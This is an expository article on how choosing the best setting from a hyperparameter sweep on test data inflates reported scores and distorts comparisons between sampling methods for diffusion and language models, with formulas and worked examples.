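# Reporting the best setting from a sweep: how selection on test data distorts comparisons of sampling methods

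## How sampling methods are compared

A sampling method, or sampler, is the procedure that draws outputs from a trained generative model. After training has fixed the weights of a neural network, the sampler calls the network repeatedly and turns its predictions into a picture, a paragraph or a solved puzzle. For the same network, the choice of sampler can change both the quality of the outputs and the time needed to produce them. Researchers therefore keep proposing new samplers and publishing tables that compare them with older ones.

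Nearly every sampler has numbers that the user must choose. A setting is one complete choice of these numbers, such as temperature 0.7 with a top-p cut-off of 0.9. Researchers don't know beforehand which setting suits a given sampler and network, so they try a set of them, called a sweep or grid. Many papers report only the best score from a sweep on the test data. That score tends to be too high because the best setting usually wins partly by luck, and the excess may differ between the two samplers being compared.

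### Three families of sampler

Image diffusion models learn to undo noise. In training, a clean image $x_0$ becomes a noisy one,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t z,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise and the signal-to-noise ratio $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ falls as the time $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $z$; subtracting that prediction from $x_t$ and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise and works through a decreasing list of times. At each step it calls the network once, splits the current image into estimated clean image and estimated noise, and mixes the two again with less of the noise. DDIM, a common deterministic sampler, does just this. DDPM, the older stochastic sampler, also injects fresh noise at every step. The original DDPM took 1,000 steps. DDIM and the "higher-order" solvers, which combine several network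 predictions in one update, need only tens, according to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*.

The user of an image sampler chooses the number and spacing of the time steps, the order of the solver and the amount of fresh noise. Setting the noise can take several parameters. *SEEDS* (2023) lists four for the stochastic sampler of EDM, a widely used family of image models. One sets the overall amount of added noise, two set the range of noise levels in which the sampler adds it, and one sets the scale of that noise.

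Discrete diffusion applies the same idea to sequences of tokens, such as pieces of words or the digits of a Sudoku. Masked diffusion corrupts a sequence by replacing tokens with a blank mask symbol, and uniform diffusion replaces them with random tokens. Generation with masked diffusion starts with every unknown position blank. At each step the network gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every blank position, and the sampler selects which positions to fill and draws tokens for them. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular rules for selecting positions. One fills a fixed number of positions per step, starting with those where the network is most confident. The other fills every position whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so the number filled per step varies with the text. The user sets that number or threshold, along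 with a token temperature, which controls how random the drawn tokens are. Some samplers also have a position temperature, which controls how random the order of filling is, and many have a block length because they finish one block of text before they start the next.

In *An ODE-Based Sampler for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues, 2026), the setting includes the temperature and also a choice between "refresh" and "bridge" sampling. With either method, the few-step models first guess the entire clean sequence. Refresh sampling then adds fresh noise to the guess, at the next, lower noise level, without using the current state. Bridge sampling draws the next state using both the guess and the current state.

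Ordinary language models write one token at a time. For each candidate token $v$ the network outputs a score $z_v$, and the sampler converts scores into probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. A high temperature also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely, so most samplers truncate the list before they draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a base value times that of the most probable token. In one of its examples, a sentence about the refraction of "light" in a rainbow, the probability of "light" falls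 from 98.3% to 34.4% at temperature 3, with "sunlight" at 8.1% and "water" at 3.4%. A base value of 0.1 sets the threshold at 3.44%, so min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", whereas top-p at 0.9 also keeps "water" and other tokens.

### What the tables measure

The computation a sampler uses is measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is the number of forward passes through the network needed to produce one sample. In the simplest samplers each step takes one pass, so NFE equals the number of steps. The main solver in *SEEDS* takes three passes per step, so it has scores only at NFEs that are multiples of three. NFE is harder to count for some other samplers. A comparison "at matched NFE" gives both samplers the same number of passes.

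For images the usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features; the evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features over the real images ($r$) and over the generated ones ($g$), and then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

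A lower FID is better. FID describes a whole collection of images, commonly 50,000, so a single picture has no FID. *Forward-Value Discretization* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, DDPM needs about 40 steps to get below an FID of 3 and DDIM needs fewer than 15. The paper's tables have the typical layout, with methods along one side and NFE budgets along the other, and each cell gives the result for one method at one budget on one task. The order of the methods can change from budget to budget. On CIFAR-10 at 4 NFE, the solver UniPC-3 scores 106.07 and the paper's own F-DDIM scores 25.01, but at 10 NFE UniPC-3 is better, with 2.73 against 3.46.

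When answers are either right or wrong, researchers compare sampling methods by their accuracy on a fixed set of test items. Gourevitch and colleagues use the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in one experiment and the first 1,024 of them in another. Because sampling is random, the same setting produces different answers and a slightly different score when the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) changes. Careful researchers therefore average scores over several seeds.

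Validation data are used to make choices, such as which setting to use, and test data are used to produce the reported score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, call a model validation-tuned if its settings were chosen on validation data and test-tuned if they were chosen on the same data that produced the reported score. Some benchmarks, including ImageNet (images) and GLUE (language), withhold their official test labels, so researchers commonly report results on the set labelled "validation" or "development", which then serves as test data even though they have often tuned on it too. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) keeps the two separate when comparing samplers. It sets aside 20% of the training data, chooses each decoding method's setting there from three runs, and scores that setting on the test set in five more.

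### Three ways to fill one table

An invented example shows how much the choice of setting can matter. Samplers A and B use the same network to solve the same 500 test puzzles, and temperature is the only thing to choose. The full sweep has 18 scores (accuracy in percent):

| Sampler | Temperature | 8 NFE | 16 NFE | 32 NFE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 41.0 | 52.6 | 60.2 | 51.3 |
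| A | 0.7 | 43.2 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| A | 1.0 | 42.4 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 52.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 44.0 | 54.4 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 42.8 | 55.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 39.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 51.3 |

A paper would normally print only two rows, one per sampler. There are at least three ways to get them, here with the temperature behind each score in brackets:

| Choice of setting | Data used for the choice | Sampler | 8 NFE | 16 NFE | 32 NFE |
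|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | none of the test puzzles | A | 42.4 (1.0) | 54.8 (1.0) | 61.0 (1.0) |
| | | B | 39.6 (1.0) | 51.8 (1.0) | 62.6 (1.0) |
| One per curve | the test puzzles, averaged over budgets | A | 43.2 (0.7) | 54.0 (0.7) | 61.8 (0.7) |
| | | B | 44.0 (0.4) | 54.4 (0.4) | 60.2 (0.4) |
| Best per cell | the test puzzles, separately at each budget | A | 43.2 (0.7) | 54.8 (1.0) | 61.8 (0.7) |
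| | | B | 44.0 (0.4) | 55.2 (0.7) | 62.6 (1.0) |

The same outputs give different winners depending on how the temperature is chosen. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, A wins at 8 and 16 NFE and B wins at 32. With one temperature per curve, B wins at 8 and 16 NFE and A wins at 32. With the best temperature in each cell, B wins at all three budgets, by two to four puzzles out of 500.

Settings fixed in advance come from defaults, earlier papers or a rule of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues chose a top-p of 0.9 and min-p values of 0.05 and 0.1 based on guidelines and prior research. Olausson and colleagues fixed the position temperature of each of their two samplers across all models and tasks, partly to save computing and partly to avoid overfitting it to any one model or task.

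Per-curve selection means choosing one setting for each method and keeping it at all budgets, so that each method has a single curve of score against NFE. For their GSM8K results, Gourevitch and colleagues choose each method's combination of bridge or refresh, temperature, and where the temperature is applied. They pick the combination with the highest accuracy averaged over six budgets, measured on the same 1,024 questions that supply the plotted scores. They disclose that they had no separate tuning set.

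Per-cell selection goes further by choosing a setting separately for each cell. In the same paper's Sudoku tables, each cell reports the best of 16 settings (bridge or refresh, at eight temperatures) on 2,000 puzzles, after averaging over two seeds. The puzzles are labelled "validation", but they are used both to choose the setting and to score it, and the paper accordingly describes the entries as "descriptive maxima". Each row is a differently trained network, and the sampler setting varies within the row. For D-MMD in masked diffusion on easy puzzles, the winning temperature is 0.5, 0.1, 0.25, 0.1, 1, 0.1 and 0.5 as the budget doubles from 1 to 64 NFE. There is no obvious trend, and some of the winners were probably picked by chance.

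Selecting the best setting separately for each table cell can also favour the baseline. *A Unified Sampling Framework for Solver Searching of Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the best and worst FID among nine common settings of existing image solvers at each budget. The best of the nine is a stronger baseline than any single solver. On CIFAR-10 at 5 NFE, the best FID was 23.44 and the worst was 288.12.

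Both kinds of selection can also use separate validation puzzles, with the test puzzles used only for the final scores. How finely to select settings and which data to select them on are separate decisions, though papers often conflate them.

### Why researchers sweep at all

A reader might conclude that everyone should simply use one common setting. That can be just as unfair. The same temperature does not do the same thing to two networks if one of them makes sharper predictions than the other, and this is the reason Gourevitch and colleagues give for sweeping a temperature grid. Samplers also differ in how much heat they tolerate. In the GSM8K results of Nguyen and colleagues, top-p and min-p are close at temperature 0.7, with 36.09% and 35.18%. At 1.5 top-p has collapsed to 0.68% while min-p still gets 18.42%. A comparison at 1.5 alone would show a huge gap, but a user who wants correct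 answers would run either sampler at 0.7. (What such results say about min-p in general is in dispute; Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reject the original paper's conclusions.)

For diffusion language models Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, make the case in general terms. A common score for generated text is generative perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a reference language model; lower counts as better. They show that

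$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\big(\mathrm{KL} + H\big),$$

where KL is the divergence of the generated text's distribution from the reference model's, and $H$ is the entropy, or diversity, of the generated text. Turning the temperature down lowers $H$. If KL stays put while $H$ drops by 0.3, perplexity falls by about a quarter, although the text has come no closer to the reference. In their example, small changes of temperature among three methods are enough to reverse the ranking, and every version looks reasonable. Their remedy is a sweep: run each method over a range of temperatures, plot perplexity against entropy, and compare the whole curves at equal entropy.

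There are also good reasons to let the setting change with the budget. In image diffusion, *SA-Solver* (2023) finds that adding little noise works best when the number of function evaluations (NFE) is small, and adding more works best when it is large. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, study a different budget, the number of attempts a language model gets at each question. They compute the best mixture of temperatures across the attempts and find that it beats any fixed single temperature by about 10% at some budgets. Most of that advantage disappears when the single temperature can vary with the number of attempts, which a table that uses one temperature for all budgets would not show.

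Settings can differ between cells of a results table without being chosen by score. For each method and NFE, *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports perplexity at the temperature that brings the entropy of the generated text closest to that of real text. This rule could select a temperature with a poor perplexity, which the paper would still have to report.

A sweep is often the only fair way to find out how well a sampler can perform, but reporting the best score from the sweep as the result causes problems. If two samplers have each been swept and one has a higher best score, when does that gap show that it is the better sampler?

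## Why the best score in a sweep is too high

A setting can score above its true quality because the test items happen to suit it or the random numbers happen to favor it. A researcher who keeps only the highest score tends to pick such a setting, so the reported score is too high on average even if each setting's score is unbiased on its own.

### Shared noise and own noise

Let $\mu_k$ be the true quality of setting $k$, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of fresh test items. What the researcher measures in the sweep is

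$$s_k = \mu_k + c + e_k.$$

Here $c$ is the shared noise. All the settings are tested on the same items, so if the test set happens to contain many easy puzzles, all the scores rise together. Setting $k$'s own noise, $e_k$, is the rest of the error, which reflects how much better or worse than usual the setting did on these items with these seeds. Both noise terms average zero over many repetitions of the experiment.

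The researcher now reports the highest score. Since every score contains the same $c$, it comes out of the maximum:

$$\max_k s_k = c + \max_k\,(\mu_k + e_k).$$

Shared noise does not affect which setting wins. It can make the reported number wrong, but it averages zero whichever setting the researcher chooses. Each setting's own noise helps decide the winner. If $k^*$ is the winning setting, the selection bias is the average of $e_{k^*}$.

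That average is never negative. Let $b$ be the setting that is truly best. The winner scored at least as high as $b$, so $\mu_{k^*}+e_{k^*} \ge \mu_b+e_b$, and therefore

$$e_{k^*} \ge e_b + (\mu_b-\mu_{k^*}).$$

$e_b$ averages zero because $b$ does not depend on the measurements. The bracket is zero or positive, so the bias is at least as large as the quality the researcher loses, on average, by picking the wrong setting. The bias is at most the average value of the largest $e_k$ in the sweep, and it equals that value when all the settings are equally good.

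For equally good settings the size is easy to calculate. Suppose the own noises are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{own}}$. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, work through the calculation for the best of several trained networks. The largest of $K$ draws lies below a value $x$ only if all $K$ do, which has probability $F(x)^K$, where $F(x)$ is the probability for one draw. The average of that distribution is a constant $m_K$ times the standard deviation, so

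$$\text{bias} = \sigma_{\text{own}}\, m_K.$$

Bajgar and colleagues give $m_5 = 1.163$ and $m_{10} = 1.539$. For 16 settings the constant is about 1.77. A popular shortcut replaces $m_K$ with $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, which needs only a pocket calculator:

| Settings tried ($K$) | Expected maximum ($m_K$) | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
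| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

The shortcut is an upper bound. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max e_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max e_k}\big] \le \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_k}\big] = K e^{\lambda^2\sigma_{\text{own}}^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma_{\text{own}}$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max e_k] \le \sigma_{\text{own}}\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The second inequality replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms, which makes the bound loose. At 16 settings the bound is a third too high, but it holds even if the own noises are not independent.

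Both columns grow slowly with the number of settings. Going from 16 settings to 100 raises the bias by about 40%, while quadrupling the test set halves it. For a metric where lower is better, such as FID, the same holds with the sign reversed, so the lowest score in the sweep is too low.

### A worked example

Suppose that a sampler solves 40% of all puzzles at each of 16 settings, and that a researcher tests them on 2,000 puzzles. (These are the grid and test-set sizes behind each Sudoku cell of Gourevitch and colleagues; the accuracy and the correlations here are invented.) The standard error of one score is

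$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{2000}} = 1.10 \text{ points}.$$

If the errors of the 16 scores are independent, all of this is own noise, and the bias is $1.10 \times 1.77$, or about 1.9 points. On average, the researcher would report 41.9% for a sampler that solves 40%.

Independence is unrealistic, though. It would mean that a puzzle which defeats the sampler at temperature 0.5 is no more likely than any other to defeat it at 0.7. If the scores instead correlate at $\rho = 0.8$, the shared noise accounts for 80% of the variance and the own noise for 20%. Then

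$$\sigma_{\text{own}} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho} = 1.10 \times \sqrt{0.2} = 0.49 \text{ points},$$

and the bias falls to about 0.9 points.

A researcher who has kept the result for each puzzle can calculate $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ without guessing the correlation. If two equally good settings disagree on a fraction $d$ of the $n$ items, with one right and the other wrong, then $\sigma_{\text{own}} = \sqrt{d/(2n)}$. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to disagreement on 9.6% of the puzzles, or 192 of the 2,000. If the errors were independent, the settings would disagree on 48%. In a real sweep, neighbouring temperatures will probably disagree less than distant ones, which lowers the bias further because settings with nearly identical results add few new chances of a lucky score.

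Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, ran into this distinction while auditing their own program, which searches automatically for a good prediction model and had been scoring every candidate on the test data. With about 40 candidates per search and the full standard error of a score as $\sigma$, the formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ predicted an inflation of 1.30 percentage points. The measured inflation was about a fifth of that. They attribute the difference mainly to the shared test rows, though they also measured from a higher baseline, a candidate already well chosen on other data, while the formula starts from the average candidate. They still recommend the formula as a quick screen, because a margin smaller than the bound is not safe evidence of an improvement. However, a bound five times too high will also cast doubt on many real improvements.

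The same arithmetic applies to per-curve selection. If the researcher chooses the setting with the best average over six budgets, and each setting's own noise is independent across budgets, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of $0.49/\sqrt{6} = 0.20$ points. The selected curve is then 0.35 points too high on average, compared with 0.87 points for every cell under per-cell selection. Per-curve selection has a smaller advantage if a setting that scores high by chance on the test puzzles at 8 NFE also does so on the same puzzles at 16.

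### When the settings truly differ

The best score is inflated most when all sixteen settings are equally good. If one setting is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of the noise, so the noise in its score averages zero.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated the cases in between for three options with equally spaced true values. Their article printed wrong figures for the bias, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. With distances in units of the standard deviation of the noise, some of the corrected results are:

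| Distance between neighbouring true values | Bias | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The bias falls slowly at first as the settings move apart. With an own noise of 0.49 points, as in the example, the bias is 0.41 points for three identical settings, 0.38 when they are 0.2 points apart, and 0.1 when they are a full point apart.

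The withdrawn figures were much smaller, for instance 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a distance of 1. They match a different quantity, the excess of the highest score over the true value of the *best* option. The corrected figures give the excess over the true value of the *chosen* option, which at that distance is the wrong one 27% of the time. Someone who copies the winning setting from a paper should expect to fall short of the reported score by the larger figure. The smaller figure is useful for estimating what a sampler could achieve with perfect tuning.

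For a larger grid, suppose that the true qualities of the settings themselves follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$. The best measured score then exceeds the average setting by $m_K\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}$. Part of this is real and part is luck, in proportion to the two variances, so

$$\text{bias} = m_K\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}}.$$

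If the example's 16 settings have a true spread of 1 point, the winner scores about 2.0 points above the average setting. On fresh puzzles, that lead would shrink by about 0.4 points, to 1.6. Bajgar and colleagues give a matching formula for choosing a setting on validation data and reporting its score on test data. The expected gain is $m_K$ times the standard deviation of the test scores times the correlation between validation and test scores, so it includes only the repeatable part of the advantage.

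Real grids often have a few good settings and many hopeless ones, such as temperatures at which the text becomes incoherent. The hopeless settings add nothing to the bias because they can't get the best score. If 12 of the 16 settings are hopeless and the other four are equally good, the bias is about 0.5 points, the same as in a sweep of four settings. The number of settings in a grid is therefore a poor guide to the bias without knowing how many could have scored best.

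### The early papers

Smith and Winkler wrote about decision analysis, in which a company might estimate the value of several projects and fund the one with the highest estimate. They show that the company should expect that project to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They named this effect the optimizer's curse, but the idea is older. Their paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding from a petroleum journal and a 1974 note on bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. A 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, describes a very similar article that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and had almost no readers. That article and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and pulls extreme estimates towards its centre. In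 the example with a true spread of 1 point, this would reduce the winner's 2.0-point lead to 1.6.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed the effect in simulated medical data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 patients in two groups and 6,000 random numbers per patient standing in for gene activity. The numbers were unrelated to the groups, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. For each dataset they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data, trains on the rest and counts the errors on the part left out. They kept the parameter value with the lowest error, which averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. The same classifiers were wrong half the time on 20,000 fresh samples.

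These biases of 12 and 8 points are enormous because the datasets were tiny. With 40 patients the standard error of an error rate near 50% is about 8 points, against 1.1 points for the 2,000 puzzles above, so the figures don't carry over to benchmarks of ordinary size. The mechanism does. Varma and Simon explain it with $K$ equally good parameter values, each of which has an even chance of coming out below the true error. The probability that the lowest of them does so is

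$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K,$$

which for 16 values is all but certain. This formula assumes independent errors. With a lot of shared noise the probability is smaller, because an unusually hard test set can push all 16 scores to the wrong side together.

They also separate two biases that are easy to confuse. Cross-validation has an "inherent bias", which can go in either direction, even before anyone selects a setting. For example, it trains on slightly less data than the final classifier gets, so it tends to overstate the error. Selection adds a "parameter selection bias", which always makes the result look better than it is, so the two biases can partly cancel.

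*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the main point back further, to the statistician Stone, who treated choosing a model and assessing it as separate tasks. Cawley and Talbot (2010) then brought it to machine learning in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Researchers usually praise a selection criterion for being unbiased, meaning that its average error is zero. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance, which is a small $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ in the notation used here, matters at least as much, because variance lets the selection overfit.

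Selection can also happen outside tuning. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* distinguishes choosing the best parameters for a method from choosing the best method, and warns against reporting only the best of its 124 results. If researchers try five variants of a new sampler at 16 settings each and present only the best variant at its best setting, they are reporting the maximum of 80 scores.

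### Where the noise comes from

The noise in a benchmark score comes mainly from which items are in the test set and which random numbers the sampler used on them.

The draw of test items produces most of the shared noise, but also some own noise. For instance, a low temperature may suit puzzles with one forced move after another, while a high one may suit puzzles that need a lucky guess. A test set with unusually many forced-move puzzles would then favour the low temperature. This noise counts as error only if the claim extends beyond these 2,000 puzzles, as claims about samplers nearly always do.

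Sampling seeds mostly produce own noise, because each setting gets its own random numbers. Averaging over several seeds reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of items. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a second seed cuts the bias from 0.87 to 0.61 points if all the own noise comes from seeds. If it all comes from the choice of puzzles, adding seeds does not reduce the bias. Using the same random numbers for every setting can also help, since it turns some of the own noise into shared noise.

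Scores also depend on the random numbers used in *training*. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained 100,000 copies of one language-tagging network for each of seven tasks, changing only the seed. The rank correlation between a copy's score on the development data and its score on the test data ranged from −0.02 to 0.42, so the best copy on one dataset was often unremarkable on the other. Kyutai (2026), a research laboratory, took 25 image networks trained from one recipe and drew images from each with ten seeds. FID varied much more between networks than between draws. When researchers compare samplers on a single trained network, luck in training is the same for every setting and so can't favor one over another, but the result may not hold for another network.

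### Noise in FID

FID uses the same real images for every setting and has no test items in the usual sense. Its randomness comes from the images the sampler generates. The number of generated images matters in two ways.

FID computed from few images is too high on average. Even a perfect generator would score above zero, because the average features of a finite sample always differ a little from the true average. FID squares this difference, so errors in either direction raise the score. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (Khan, 2026), which tested two samplers at four budgets each on CIFAR-10, FID from 25,000 images was higher than FID from 50,000 in all eight cases, by 0.66 on average with a standard deviation of 0.16. With 10,000 images, the FID of one DDIM baseline rose from 21.88 to 24.37.

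This finite-sample bias is an inherent bias in Varma and Simon's sense. It raises FID, while selection lowers it. It affects all settings in a sweep by roughly the same amount, so it has little influence on which one scores best. But comparing scores from different numbers of images can mislead. A best-of-sweep FID from 10,000 images can look unimpressive next to another method's published score from 50,000 and still be too low an estimate of that setting's expected FID at 10,000 images.

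Selection bias depends on the random variation that remains when the number of images is fixed. Khan puts this noise floor at about 0.05 for 25,000 images and ±0.4 for 10,000. Both numbers are rough. Khan gives no derivation for the first and gets the second by doubling the 0.16 above and rounding up. But part of that 0.16 reflects the sampler rather than chance, since the offset averages 0.76 for DDIM and 0.56 for DDPM. If both figures are taken at face value as the noise in each setting's score, 0.4 would make the best of 16 equally good settings look 0.7 better than it is, and 0.05 would make it look 0.09 better.

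Each schedule's own noise in Khan's experiment was probably much smaller than 0.4, because every schedule started from the same seeds. Khan tests whether it helps to let the noise level rise again partway through sampling, and sweeps 42 versions with 10,000 images each. The seven mildest versions are nearly identical, and their scores all lie within 0.11 of one another. Khan's claim that all differences within a table come from the schedules is too strong, because different schedules still turn the same starting noise into different images.

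None of the 42 versions beat the ordinary schedule. Selection bias makes this conclusion safer, because the best of 42 noisy scores had a good chance of overstating how good that version was, yet it was still worse than the baseline's single score.

### The minimum of several FID runs

Some image papers report the lowest FID from several runs of the same setting with different seeds, so the best score is already selected before any sweep begins.

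The papers on the EDM image models provide a clear example. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) introduced EDM and measured FID on 50,000 generated images. To mark where a sampler's curve levels off, it uses the smallest NFE whose FID is within 3% of the lowest observed, which is a sensible allowance for noise. In the later *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2024), each FID is the minimum of three independent evaluations of the same model, according to a table caption.

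The three runs have the same true quality, so the lowest FID is better than the average only by luck. With three runs, the printed FID is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the expected result of a single run. Anyone who repeats the measurement once has a one-in-four chance of matching or beating the printed number, because the new run would have to be the best of four.

This bias hardly matters in the 2024 table. The entries fall from 8.00 to 2.56 as the network improves, and the smallest step is 0.15. If the runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, each entry would be 0.04 too low, and most of that error would cancel when comparing entries because they all get the same treatment.

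Keeping the lowest FID from repeated runs distorts the result more when the researcher also picks the best setting from a sweep. Suppose a researcher tries 16 equally good settings, runs each three times, and keeps the lowest FID for each setting and then the lowest across settings. The reported FID is the minimum of 48 runs, which is about 2.2 standard deviations too low. If the researcher instead averages the three runs of each setting and picks the best average, the reported FID is only 1.0 standard deviation too low.

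## How selection creates gaps between methods

The best defence of reporting the top score from a sweep is that a comparison only needs the difference between two scores. If every method gets the same treatment, every score is too high by roughly the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes the excess. Suppose a researcher tests samplers A and B on the same items and reports each one's best setting. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the true quality of the two chosen settings, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ for the two selection biases, the reported gap is on average

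$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_A-\mu_B] + (\beta_A-\beta_B).$$

Noise shared by both methods cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If selection biases both scores by the same amount, the expected gap between them is still correct.

Fregonara and colleagues suspect that many researchers tune on test data because they assume this. They add that someone who tunes on validation data is at a disadvantage when comparing with published test-tuned scores, but that it is reasonable to compare test-tuned scores with one another if everyone discloses the tuning. The argument holds only if the true differences between methods exceed the differences in luck. In their experiments, test-tuning raised scores almost uniformly.

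Cawley and Talbot found that selection on test data can favor one method even when every method is treated the same way. They compared three similar classifiers on thirteen small datasets. With careful tuning, the three were practically tied, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then tried a popular shortcut, which tunes on only the first five of many random splits of the data and uses the median of the resulting settings for all the splits, so that some of the test data influences the tuning. When only kernel ridge regression got the shortcut, its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others. When all three got it, the ranks were 1.54, 2.23 and 2.23, so kernel ridge regression kept more than half of its false lead.

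The shortcut simply helped one classifier more than another. On a heart disease dataset it lowered the error rate of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.27. (Not all of this was contamination. A median of five settings is also a better setting than most of the five, and the shortcut still looked too good on artificial data with no overlap between tuning and test items.)

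### Why the biases differ

A simple calculation shows how easily the biases can come apart. Suppose that all the settings of A and B are equally good, and that their own noises are independent and equally large. Each setting then has the same chance of getting the highest score of all. If A has $K_A$ settings and B has $K_B$, A comes out ahead with probability

$$\frac{K_A}{K_A+K_B}.$$

Equal grids give each sampler an even chance of coming out ahead. The table shows four cases where the chances are uneven, even though the samplers are equally good at their best settings. Each score's own noise is 0.5 points, except for scores averaged over three seeds. "Tied" settings have the same true quality.

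| Sampler A | Sampler B | Bias of A | Bias of B | False gap | A scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tied settings | 16 tied settings | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 80% |
| 16 tied settings | one dominant setting | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 16 tied settings, one seed each | 16 tied settings, three seeds each | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.37 | about 89% |
| 16 tied settings, chosen on test data | 16 tied settings, chosen on validation data | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 94% |

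A larger grid raises the best score only slightly, because the expected maximum grows slowly, but it greatly raises the chance of winning a comparison. Zhang and Zhao compared their search program with a small fixed pool of models on 1,635 datasets, taking the best test score from each. The search won on 87.8% of the datasets, but it had tried a median of 48 candidates, against at most twelve in the pool. If all the candidates had been equally good, the search would have won 80% of the time against a pool of twelve and 87% against a pool of seven, the number of classifiers in the pool. The win rate alone was therefore hardly evidence that the search worked.

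Adding hyperparameters can even make the worse method look better. Cawley and Talbot tuned two versions of kernel ridge regression, one with a single width for all input variables and one with a separate width for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. It reached a better value of the tuning criterion on 11 of the 13 datasets, but had a higher test error on 10 of them. On the heart data, the flexible version had a criterion of 37.0, compared with 42.6 for the simple one (lower is better), but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7%.

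Grids of equal size don't guarantee equal biases, because one sampler may perform about equally well at every setting while another peaks at one. Suppose a flat sampler has a true solve rate of 50% at all 16 settings, while a peaked sampler has a true rate of 50% at one temperature and almost zero at the other 15. If each setting's score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the flat sampler's best score is on average $0.5 \times 1.77 = 0.88$ points too high, where 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws. The peaked sampler's best score has no such bias, because the same setting scores highest every time. The paper's table would typically show 50.9 for the flat sampler and 50.0 for the peaked one.

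More test data would shrink this gap but would not make the wrong ranking less likely. With four times as many puzzles, the average gap falls to 0.44 points, yet the flat sampler still comes out ahead in 16 of 17 repetitions. In a table with 20 independent cells of this kind, the flat sampler would lead in about 19, and a reader could easily mistake that consistency for a small but dependable improvement.

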